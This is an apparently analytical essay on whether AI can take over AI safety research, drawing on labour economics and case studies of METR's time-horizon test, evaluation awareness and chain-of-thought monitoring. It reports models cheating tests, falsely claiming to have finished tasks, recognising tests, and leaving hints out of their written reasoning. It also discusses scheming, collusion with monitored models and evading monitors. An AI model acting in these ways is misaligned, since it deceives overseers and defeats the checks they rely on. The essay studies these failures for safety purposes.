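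People make undetected errors in safety research too, so the argument needs a reason to think that AI's errors are worse. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons besides shared biases. The most important is that AI is trained on human approval. If reviewers reward research that looks right to them, training removes the errors they can see and leaves the ones they can't. An agent may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, because no human colleague would make them. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

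The quantity of AI research is another problem, because reviewers miss more when they have to read quickly. To reduce how much people must read, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring those studies by whether another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. Some arguments about very advanced systems might use concepts that people can't follow at all, and condensing those arguments wouldn't help.

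Current models sometimes present failure as success when a task is too hard for them. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch most of these errors fairly easily because a program either works or doesn't. The figures don't measure how often models would do the same on fuzzy tasks, where nobody could count the cases.

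The main reply is that safety researchers won't have to solve this problem alone. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that flattery and cheating on tests also get in the way of automating profitable work, including the research that makes AI more capable. Companies that want AI to design products or find new cancer treatments also have to learn how to judge its work, and they have plenty of money to spend on the problem. On this view, the difficulty of supervising AI delays the automation of safety research no more than it delays the automation of other work.

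Carlsmith argues that safety research may not be able to rely fully on solutions from other industries. Those industries may tolerate errors that safety research can't, and they may find their solutions only after AI has started to improve itself quickly, leaving little time to use them. Companies may also have less need to solve the hardest problems. For example, a business strategy is hard to judge when someone proposes it, but after a few years the company can see whether it made money.

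One technique that might make hard-to-supervise work safe to delegate is to train agents on related tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then design a new experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the wrong thing. People also can't measure whether the skill carried over unless they can judge the new experiment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI's success at writing isn't evidence that skills carry over to fuzzy work, because people can recognise good writing, so ordinary training on human feedback explains that success.

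The other technique is scalable oversight. In a debate, for example, two agents argue about a claim until the dispute comes down to one step that a person can judge. But some of the smaller questions remain fuzzy, such as how much we can learn about the next agent from an experiment on a deliberately corrupted model. The answers are also probabilities that depend on one another, while existing methods assume they combine in a simple way. Carlsmith argues by analogy that a large team of average online gig workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, even if the work were split into small pieces and AI systems debated each one. He adds, though, that the immediate goal is to check research at the level of the best human experts, which is much easier than checking superhuman research.

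### Checks that could cause the harm

A related argument is that checking the work can itself be dangerous. According to *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, researchers often have to choose between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients is a direct test, but if the drug is poisonous, it kills them before anyone knows. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but a good result may mean little for patients.

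Someone training an AI to make money can make the feedback more direct in steps, rewarding it for the value of a pretend investment account, then of a real one, then of a whole company. The financial and legal risks rise with each step, but even a reckless company would survive several attempts and learn from them. Research on AI capabilities works similarly, since a poor research idea sooner or later leads to a poor benchmark score. But nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then adjust its training.

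The argument compares alignment directly with other research, as the claim of a longer delay requires. The argument is that AI may have nothing safe to learn alignment research from, not that AI is worse at it. If this difference persists while AI improves itself, automated alignment research could fall behind automated capabilities research even if the alignment problem is solvable. There is no exact way to compare the two fields' speed of progress, so the practical question is whether a solution for a given level of ability arrives before models reach that level.

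Readers of the note offered two objections. One was that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between models as releases become more frequent, so lessons from one model should mostly hold for the next. But danger doesn't rise as smoothly as test scores. A model either has a realistic chance of escaping human control or it doesn't, and experience with models that had no such chance may reveal little about the first one that does. The other objection was that people also find alignment hard without a measurable goal. This is true, but it counts more against people having an advantage in the work than against the note, which compares alignment with capabilities research, not people with machines.

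Much safety work can be verified safely. Testers can run an attack on a chatbot in a closed environment, and anyone can see whether the chatbot gave forbidden help. The argument applies to judgements about what very capable systems would do with real power. These judgements matter more than most safety tasks, but they take up a small part of the field's working time.

### Putting each model to work on the next

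Carlsmith sorts research by the tools available for evaluating it. In "number-go-up" work, researchers judge results by a score. In normal science, they run experiments, test predictions and check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, they can only think about a claim and argue over it. These categories don't depend on how deep the ideas are. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because it made predictions that others could test.

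He thinks much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of judging, so AI should be able to take it over first. Huge numbers of automated researchers could then work on how to check AI's work, by comparing methods of scalable oversight, studying how behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones and trying to interpret models' internal workings. The results would help people decide when to trust AI with conceptual research. If this works, AI would take over the hard-to-supervise tasks too, but after the others.

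This is the best answer to Bowkis and colleagues, though it depends on how much the experiments can help. Testing an oversight method requires cases where somebody knows the right answer, and conceptual research offers few of those. Bowkis and colleagues propose ways around this, such as using tasks that experts can judge easily and other people can't, with the experts supplying the answers. Success on those tasks would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the method works when no expert knows the answer. The 2026 experiments can't settle the point, as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* acknowledges that its results may not carry over to open-ended work.

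Carlsmith uses the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that building one won't require large conceptual advances. He also sees reasons why conceptual work might be easier to automate than experimental work, since it doesn't have to wait for experiments to run. In 2025 he found the leading models better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates. But he concedes that the argument for an alignment MVP's safety would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

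People may still have a role when such a system arrives. Carlsmith distinguishes its arrival from a "hand-off", the point at which people no longer contribute anything meaningful to the safety or quality of the research. Before a hand-off, the AI could continue its research while people read the results as they came out and intervened only when they saw a problem. This weakens the last step of the moving-target argument, because a few reviewers might oversee a thousand times as much research as the field produces now. People could then remain necessary while demand for them stopped growing.

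Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, is more concerned with timing, and wants developers to immediately start using each AI system to improve the safety of the next one. He distinguishes "pipeline automation", in which AI carries out procedures that people have designed, from "research automation", in which AI also comes up with the ideas. When he wrote, he thought AI was ready for a good deal of pipeline automation but doubted that it was ready for research automation.

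If people do their part of the work before a new model exists, the model could be used in safety work very soon after it arrives, at least for tasks that somebody has foreseen. In monitoring, for example, one model watches another for bad behaviour. The developer prepares beforehand tests of whether the new model would collude with the model it is watching, a way to detect deliberate underperformance, and procedures for automated attacks. When the model arrives, the developer runs these checks and, if the model passes, puts it to work in the procedures at once.

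Hobbhahn also suspects that AI could learn to write safety tests at least one model generation before it could automate AI research in general, because writing tests is a narrower skill. The AI writing the tests may not need to be as capable as the model it tests. A weaker AI can test whether a model tends to lie by setting up a situation in which lying would benefit that model. Testing what a stronger model can do is harder, but a weaker AI might set problems that it can't solve itself, as long as a program can check the answers.

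He expects people to keep threat modelling for longer, and he lists things that extra intelligence may barely speed up, such as improving physical security and changing an organisation's habits. Researchers would move from running experiments to steering a fleet of automated researchers. They would have to specify projects precisely enough to hand over, then choose among thousands of proposals with little time for each, knowing that some agents might be trying to game the selection. He writes that AI systems as good at safety research as the best people will supersede almost all of the preparatory work, and that its purpose is to gain a head start of a few months or years. On that view, a short-lived task can still be well worth a person's time.

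### The last human task

Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, "Fully automating AI alignment research seems a contradiction in terms." Creating the AI that takes over the research would itself be alignment work, the last that people do. Once people start a self-improving system with an automated alignment researcher attached and then take no further part, the combination is either aligned with humanity or it isn't. The automated researcher can only protect people's interests as well as people managed to build it, and Conitzer doubts that they could build it well without a clear picture of what a self-improving AI would become.

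He allows one possible exception. If the automated researcher could simulate human beings perfectly, it could in a sense keep consulting them. Perfect simulation is impossible at present, and an imperfect simulation would rely on the AI's learned model of human beings, which is one of the things alignment work is supposed to get right.

This supports the moving-target argument less than it seems to. It identifies a task that people can't pass to AI without having already done it, but that task is the last one, so it gives people one very important job rather than continuing work. This reasoning also applies only when people withdraw completely. In Carlsmith's picture, they keep reading the research and can step in, so no single act has to settle everything.

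Conitzer doubts that people could keep meaningful control over AI safety decisions for long. He gives the example of a judge deciding on bail, who is unlikely to overrule an opaque computer program that has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a simple program on a familiar question, people will find it very hard to push back against a superhuman AI's argument about an even more capable AI. If AI self-improvement really took off, decisions might also come too quickly or be too complex for people to handle. People would keep their positions and their right to object, but their approval would no longer mean much.

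### Whether flawed judgement is a reason to keep people

Hard-to-supervise tasks are a weak argument for keeping human work, because human judgement by definition goes wrong systematically on them. Bowkis and colleagues say the errors arise whether people or agents trained on human feedback do the work. The fact that nobody can check the AI's answer is therefore no evidence that a person's answer would be better. The same is true of tasks that are unsafe to verify, since a human assessor can't release the model and watch what happens either.

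People do have one advantage over AI, because others know more about them. Carlsmith notes that a research director usually has good reason to believe a colleague is trying to find the truth, and can rely on this when the colleague's work is hard to judge. Such evidence is scarcer for AI, but that reflects how well people currently understand AI systems, and research on reading models' internal activity aims to improve that understanding.

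People may also make different mistakes from AIs, which can make a human the more useful reviewer even when an AI is better in general. Suppose an AI reviewer catches nine out of ten errors in ordinary research and a human catches seven. If the AI is a copy of the agent that wrote the research, it may catch hardly any of the errors that agent overlooked, while the human still catches seven in ten.

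The advantage disappears if the company then trains the AI author on the human reviewer's approval. The training removes the errors the reviewer would have caught and leaves the ones people miss. To keep human checks useful, a company has to keep some reviewers whose verdicts are never used in training. A model from a rival company, trained on different data, might do the same job, though AI companies use many of the same sources and methods.

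So flawed human judgement is a moderate reason to keep people as independent checkers, and hardly any reason to trust them with the decision alone. It is a stronger reason to wait. If neither people nor AI can be shown to judge a model's safety reliably, a company can decline to release the model, and hiring more people does not remove the need for that option. In the meantime, people would have work to do in finding out who or what judges well. For example, agents and people could both try to complete research projects whose results are known to the experimenters but came out too late to be in the AI's training data.

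### One release decision

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a company must decide whether to release a new model. Its agents have run the model through 20,000 test scenarios without one case of serious misconduct, and ten studies suggest that it isn't scheming.

If 20,000 independent trials produce no failures, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 3 in 20,000. For a model that will handle ten million tasks a day, that result is still compatible with about 1,500 serious failures daily. An AI can do this calculation and work out how many more trials would bring the figure down to an acceptable level. Großmann (2026) warns in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that even very rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times.

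The sum is valid only if the scenarios are a fair sample of real use and the model behaves the same way in both. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers trained models further on texts describing how safety tests work, and the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. The models may have scored well partly because they recognised the tests. He also cites a proof that a finite number of observations can't, in general, certify a model's behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. This worst-case result doesn't prevent a company from certifying a model for a narrow use, but for a general-purpose model, someone has to judge how closely the tests resemble real use.

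Suppose that before the ten studies, the company thought there was a 50% chance that the model was scheming. A harmless model would pass every study, while a scheming model would have a 50% chance of passing each one. If the studies are independent, a scheming model has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. If the model passes them all, the estimated chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

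All ten studies rely on one theory of how scheming would show itself, and if the theory is wrong, a scheming model would pass all of them. If there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, the estimated chance of scheming is about 17%. Ten more studies based on the same theory would leave that estimate unchanged, though it would appear to drop to one in a million if the studies were treated as independent.

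| Chance that the shared theory is wrong | Chance that the model is scheming, after ten reassuring studies |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% |

An agent can fill in this table in a second, and could have designed and run all ten studies. But the answer depends almost entirely on the number in the left-hand column, which no test result provides. If the agent says 1%, the company has little way of checking that. Its own researchers might say 20%, and the company couldn't verify that either. The researchers' estimate is still useful because they were trained differently from the agents who chose the theory and may think of a reason to doubt it that the agents didn't.

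Carlsmith would turn as much of the question as possible into an experiment. The company could ask for a study that doesn't depend on the theory, perhaps one that trains a small model to scheme in a way the theory doesn't predict and tests whether the ten methods catch it. AI could suggest and run that study too, and the result would narrow the range in the left-hand column. Some doubt would remain about whether the small model resembles the real one. If the company's best people and its agents still put the chance that the theory is wrong anywhere between 1% and 50%, the risk of releasing a scheming model is between 1% and 33%, and the company has good reason to hold the release.

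## New work after earlier technologies

The moving-target argument sounds plausible partly because something similar has happened before. Since the Industrial Revolution, machines have taken over one kind of work after another, and people have found other things to do. Economists have tried to measure how much new work made up for the work lost to machines, mostly in the United States, where the census has kept lists of job titles for decades.

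### Counting new job titles

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 60% of American workers in 2018 held job titles that the census had not yet listed in 1940. The figure was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers.

Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words. Coders at the Census Bureau sort the answers into several hundred occupations using an index of about 35,000 specific titles. When they keep meeting a job that the index doesn't cover, their managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared each edition of the index with the one before, using software that tolerates small differences in wording. They then checked the results by hand and discarded titles that were new only in name, such as "software applications developer", because "software developer" was already there. They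 kept "airplane designer", which the Bureau added in 1950, and "cybersecurity analyst", from the 2018 edition.

The Census Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues estimated it. If 30 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, they assume that 30% of its workers hold new titles. They tested this on the 1940 census, for which the original answers survive. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have a larger share of their workers in new titles, though the increase was less than proportional. They call their figures approximate.

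The estimate doesn't mean that 60% of workers would otherwise have had no job. Many new titles describe an old activity that has grown or become more specialised, such as nail care. The index also lists new work late. People worked as artificial intelligence specialists in earlier decades, but the index didn't add the title until 2000 because there had been too few of them. A job that only a few hundred people do, as AI safety research was until recently, would probably not appear at all.

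To find out where new job titles come from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of jobs. They treated patents as automation if they resembled the tasks that workers do, as an automatic mail-processing machine resembles the work of mail handlers. Other patents resemble what an occupation produces, as a method of strengthening fingernails does for nail technicians, and may increase demand for that output. New titles appeared in occupations exposed to the second kind of patent, but exposure to automation patents did not predict them. The same pattern held when they used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to test whether the link was causal. In this record, automating a job does not bring new work to the people who had it unless something also makes their output more valuable.

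Demand also affects how much new work there is. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new job titles in the occupations it hit, while public spending during the Second World War may have had the opposite effect. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, people who lived in 1940 in counties that got wartime plants were more likely to be doing new work in 1950, although new work had been no more common in those counties than elsewhere in 1940.

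### The supply of new work by decade

Lin's *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2011) pioneered the method of comparing lists of job titles. A 2009 draft of the paper puts the share of employment in new work at 8.5% in 1980, 8.2% in 1990 and 4.4% in 2000, which suggests that new work was becoming scarcer.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, reach a different result using the data that Autor and colleagues collected. Job titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of employment in 1990, while those added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% in 2000. By this measure, the 1990s were a good decade for new work, though they were a poor one by the other count.

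Differences between the source lists probably explain much of the disagreement. Lin took his first two sets of new titles from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government catalogue with about 12,700 entries, and the third from the census index, which had 30,900. He found 1,152 new titles in the first set and 840 in the third, and he warns that such differences come partly from the sources. Neither series reliably shows whether new work is arriving faster or more slowly than it used to.

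In their 2018 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo used Lin's data to connect new job titles with employment. They estimate that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations whose titles or tasks changed. In a chart from the paper, reproduced by the American Economic Association, occupations with more new titles tended to grow more. One of these occupations, "management analyst", had nine titles in 1980, six of them new.

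This estimate supports the moving-target argument less strongly than it appears to, because it counts all the growth in an occupation where some titles changed, including growth in its old jobs. Growth may also have led to the new titles rather than the reverse, since a job gets its own title once enough people do it.

### Weighing new tasks against automated ones

Counts of new job titles leave out the work that was automated. In their 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo compare new tasks with automated ones, inferring the amount of each from the share of each industry's income that goes to its workers.

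The analysis starts with the wage bill, which is everything private employers pay their employees, divided by the population. Part of its growth comes from rising productivity, measured by output per person. Another part comes from activity moving between industries that pay workers different shares of their income. A third part comes from changes in the cost of labour compared with machines, which can alter workers' share even when nobody's tasks change. This third part is calculated from wages, the cost of capital and a published estimate of how easily firms switch between labour and machines.

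When changes in costs don't fully explain a change in workers' share of an industry's income, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the rest to changes in who does which tasks. Suppose the share falls by 5%, although the change in costs alone would have raised it by 1%. They count the unexplained fall of 6% as displacement, the loss of work to machines. If the share in another industry rises by more than costs can explain, they count the excess as reinstatement, the gain from new tasks. They average the changes over five years to reduce errors and add them up across industries.

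| Average effect per year on the wage bill per person | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Total growth of the wage bill | 2.5% | 1.33% |

For four decades after the war, displacement of workers by machines and reinstatement through new tasks cancelled out almost exactly, much as in the steady case of the earlier model, where new tasks arrive as fast as machines take old ones. After 1987, displacement sped up and reinstatement weakened until it offset only half of the displacement. Over the thirty years, the gap reduced demand for labour by about 10%. Most of the slowdown in the wage bill, however, came from slower productivity growth.

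History therefore supports either side of the dispute, depending on the period chosen. Acemoglu and Restrepo think the balance between automation and new tasks changed mainly because incentives did. For example, the US tax code subsidises equipment and taxes employment, and large technology companies have built their businesses on automation. If they are right, new tasks could keep pace with automation, but this isn't guaranteed.

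The method assumes that an industry doesn't automate old tasks and add new ones in the same period, but AI companies are doing both in safety research. Where an industry does both, only the difference shows up, so the figures understate both effects. The unexplained remainder could also include other things that change workers' share of income, such as work sent abroad or employers gaining more power over wages. Still, the remainder was lower in industries with more robots and more routine jobs, and higher in those with more new job titles, so it seems to capture some of what Acemoglu and Restrepo say it does.

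### Why job losses show up first

New work may also take longer to arrive than job losses do. In Esposito and Zhang's example, an established software company that uses AI to answer support requests soon needs fewer hours from its staff, because it already has the customers and the requests. A founder who uses AI to write a new program may finish the code just as quickly, but she still has to find out whether anyone wants it, make it reliable and win customers, and she may do all that without hiring anybody.

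They looked for this sequence in the spread of computers, using census records that sort firms by age. Between 1982 and 1998, firms in their first year added 2.78 million jobs a year on average, while all older firms together lost nearly a million. By 1998, firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later had 42% of all payroll jobs. These figures alone are weak evidence about technology, because a firm in its first year can only add jobs and may well add them in familiar occupations.

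Comparing industries gives a better test. Esposito and Zhang ranked 84 industries by how closely patents of the 1980s matched the tasks of their workers, then compared industries one standard deviation apart in exposure, a typical gap. By 1982, older firms in the more exposed industries had fallen behind by about 5% of the industry's 1978 employment, while newer firms had pulled ahead by less than 1%. By 1998, older firms were about 9% behind and newer firms about 6% ahead. The early losses are well established, but the later gains are uncertain and could be zero. Esposito and Zhang accept that this doesn't establish a delay of three to five years, or of any other length. The jump in new job titles in the 1990s, some two decades after the first mass-market personal computers, suggests a longer delay, though part of that delay may be because the title lists are slow to add new jobs.

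The estimates for AI come from a simulation. If AI suddenly became 50% more efficient and new projects also became easier to start, paid hours would immediately fall by 4.6% and take about three years to recover. If the efficiency gain were spread over seven years, which is closer to how firms have adopted AI so far, hours would fall by only 0.23% and recover in about seven years. Recovery depends on what people do with higher incomes. When the sudden case was simulated with people taking much more of the gain as free time, hours were still below their old level after 25 years.

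Official statistics can exaggerate the gap. If founders and contractors do the new work for one to three years before it reaches a payroll, they would show the dip of 0.23% as 0.6% to 1%. Some of the work may never reach a payroll. Esposito and Zhang cite a press report that one company pays about 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day for work on training AI, such as judging and labelling material. AI created this work, although the amount is small compared with national employment.

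Payroll data to early 2026 don't show whether AI is following the same path. Across 72 industries, those more exposed to language models didn't have clearly larger losses at existing workplaces or clearly larger gains at new ones. The simulation predicts this result, but Esposito and Zhang point out that we would also see it if AI had no effect on payrolls. Other studies they cite find 10% to 20% more new firms in industries where AI can help with starting one.

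In the simulation, AI improves once and then stays the same, so people can still do the new work when new firms are ready to hire. With a better model every few months, work that takes years to create jobs could be automated before anyone is hired to do it. Safety work can create jobs sooner because a company that wants to test its next model doesn't need to find customers first. The work exists as soon as the model does, and the delay is mostly the time it takes to find or train someone.

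### From job titles to safety tasks

A job title can stay the same while the tasks under it change completely, as when a safety researcher who used to write test scenarios by hand now supervises agents that write them. The Census Bureau also doesn't systematically remove obsolete titles. The index therefore can't show how long people kept a kind of work before machines took it over, the automation delay that the two sides disagree about.

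The lists have a more serious gap. They leave out new tasks that machines did from the start, because a task gets a job title only if people do it. Autor and colleagues think it quite plausible that automation creates such tasks, but they could not measure them. The same list of new titles could have come from an economy where machines took one new task in ten or nine in ten. According to the reply to the moving-target argument, the machines' share of new tasks is about to rise steeply.

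Most of the machines behind this record also couldn't learn, so each new task needed another invention, which often came after people had done the work long enough for engineers to understand it. Computers are a partial exception, since one machine can do a huge range of tasks with the right program. But people had to write the programs, and programming itself became new work. AI systems can now write programs and attempt some new tasks from a written description. People may therefore get a much shorter head start on new tasks than they used to, and nobody knows how much of the 60% depended on that head start.

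Finally, the record covers a whole economy, where people can leave one field for work in another. When horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread across American farms, workers' share of agricultural income fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. The new jobs were in factories, and workers' share of industrial income rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. Workers as a whole did well, but farm workers could benefit only by leaving the farm. The moving-target argument holds only if new work appears in the field where the old work disappeared, and national figures are too coarse to show whether that happens in AI safety. Roughly 600 people worked on catastrophic AI risk in 2025. Even if all of them had been in the United States, they would have been about four in every million workers there, and the whole field could vanish without changing the estimate of 60%.

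## Cases in which more capable models outran the existing safety tools

The histories of individual safety tools bear more directly on AI safety work than national employment figures do. When models outgrow a tool, it has to be repaired or replaced. If the moving-target argument is right, people will usually do that work. Five tools have a fairly full public record. For each one, we can ask which model ability changed, what stopped working, how early anyone foresaw the problem, when it arrived, who built the response, and how much of that work AI did.

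### METR's time-horizon test

METR's test measures an AI agent by the length of the tasks it can complete. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it, however long the agent takes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages their successful times. The agent tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

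p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and b controls how fast the chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a one-in-three chance of completing a four-hour one.

The curve doesn't show how much results vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

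In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 (less than fourfold growth a year), every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold a year). Part of the speed-up came from the choice of tasks. On the old collection, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year. The new collection lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models were the same.

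To find an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks at which the agent fails. The enlarged collection had only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. The horizon measurements were already imprecise. A note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. The researcher who wrote it had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

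METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task collection as nearly saturated. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, and its horizon estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. With few hard tasks left, the estimates depended increasingly on choices in the analysis. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

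This limit was predictable from METR's own trend, but it came early. When METR published its first results in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour and the doubling time was seven months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached 16 hours after 28 months, in the summer of 2027, but the limit arrived after 14 months. The pace also surprised a METR staff member, who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* in early 2026. According to the post, the older trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and the staff member's own forecasts from only a month before already looked much too conservative.

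When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on its standard setup, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. This exposed a different weakness in the test, because METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
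|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | far outside the reliable range |

The middle interval is wide, reaching more than five years of full-time work, because excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considered none of the three figures robust, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

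Longer tasks would not have solved this problem, because models can cheat on those too. Somebody has to decide whether each suspicious success was legitimate. Language models and keyword searches already flag suspicious runs, and several people then check them and settle the scores. The roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation should take about a day, but METR says the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment and tasks need repairs. As of May, METR had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. It generally attributes such gaps to limited capacity.

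METR's staff built the replacement over the following months. When METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used five tasks focused on AI research, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update with 11 contributors, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

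METR also tested whether AI could have done the repair by asking models to design new evaluations, which its researchers graded. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The summary also reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can pass the bar without being worth using.

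Of the five cases, this is the best direct evidence for the moving-target argument. The test stopped working as models became more capable, and AI could not design an acceptable replacement at the time. But the rating improved a lot in one year, so the automation delay for this kind of work may be short. METR's researchers were also grading a possible substitute for their own work, using standards that nobody can state exactly.

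Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests with automatic scoring favour clearly defined tasks, and that the models are much less able at messy real work than METR's time horizons imply. If he is right, the models became too capable for METR's tasks well before they could do the work those tasks represent. METR would need new tasks whether or not he is right.

### Models that recognise a test

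Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is probably being tested. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the danger that an AI might behave well only while people are watching it and deciding whether to trust it. The book came out about ten years before any system showed clear signs of recognising tests.

In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was asked to find a sentence about pizza toppings planted among unrelated documents, and it remarked that somebody might have put the sentence there to test its attention. This was an early sign that models could recognize when they were being tested. A year later, Needham and colleagues measured that ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by showing models transcripts of tests and of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the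 test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported a sharper change with OpenAI in September 2025. Over one training run, the share of test cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also found evidence that recognising a test makes models less likely to act covertly against their instructions.

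Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 5% of situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, testers will see misconduct in 4% of them, close to the true rate. If it recognises 95%, they will see misconduct in only 0.25%, a twentieth of the true rate. As the model recognises more tests, the factor by which they understate misconduct grows slowly at first and then quickly.

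By 2026, models' awareness that they were being tested was serious enough to stop some tests. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research saw so much of this awareness that it gave no formal assessment, because it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR noted in June that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment. These observations don't establish a trend, because they come from different models and tests. Counts based on what a model writes also miss cases where it recognizes a test but doesn't mention it.

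Developers have responded by making tests more like real use and by studying the internal activity that occurs when a model recognises a test. AI helps, for example by filtering out scenarios that look artificial. However, Bowkis and colleagues point out that models can detect who wrote a text from subtle clues. A model might therefore recognise a test written by an AI of the same family from details that no human reviewer would check. OpenAI's agents were also weak at building such tests in 2026, succeeding at only 29% of the jobs that involved creating environments for training or evaluating models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

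According to METR, ordinary tests before release can't show that a model hasn't learned to evade monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Only the company can grant that access, so more researchers or better AI wouldn't provide it.

### Written reasoning as a check

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the "chain of thought", before they answer. Developers can read it for signs of bad intentions, a check they didn't have with earlier chatbots. Progress in AI created this safety tool and then put it at risk.

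In 2023, Anthropic researchers reported in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that, on most of the tasks studied, the written reasoning of larger and more capable models was a less faithful account of how they reached their answers. In July 2025, some 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and institutes called the ability to monitor models' written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" and asked developers to protect it.

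Transformer reports that Anthropic caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaving information it had used to produce its answers out of its written reasoning. In that 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers planted hints in questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. An OpenAI experiment that year showed that penalising a model for writing down bad intentions could produce cleaner reasoning without ending the bad behaviour.

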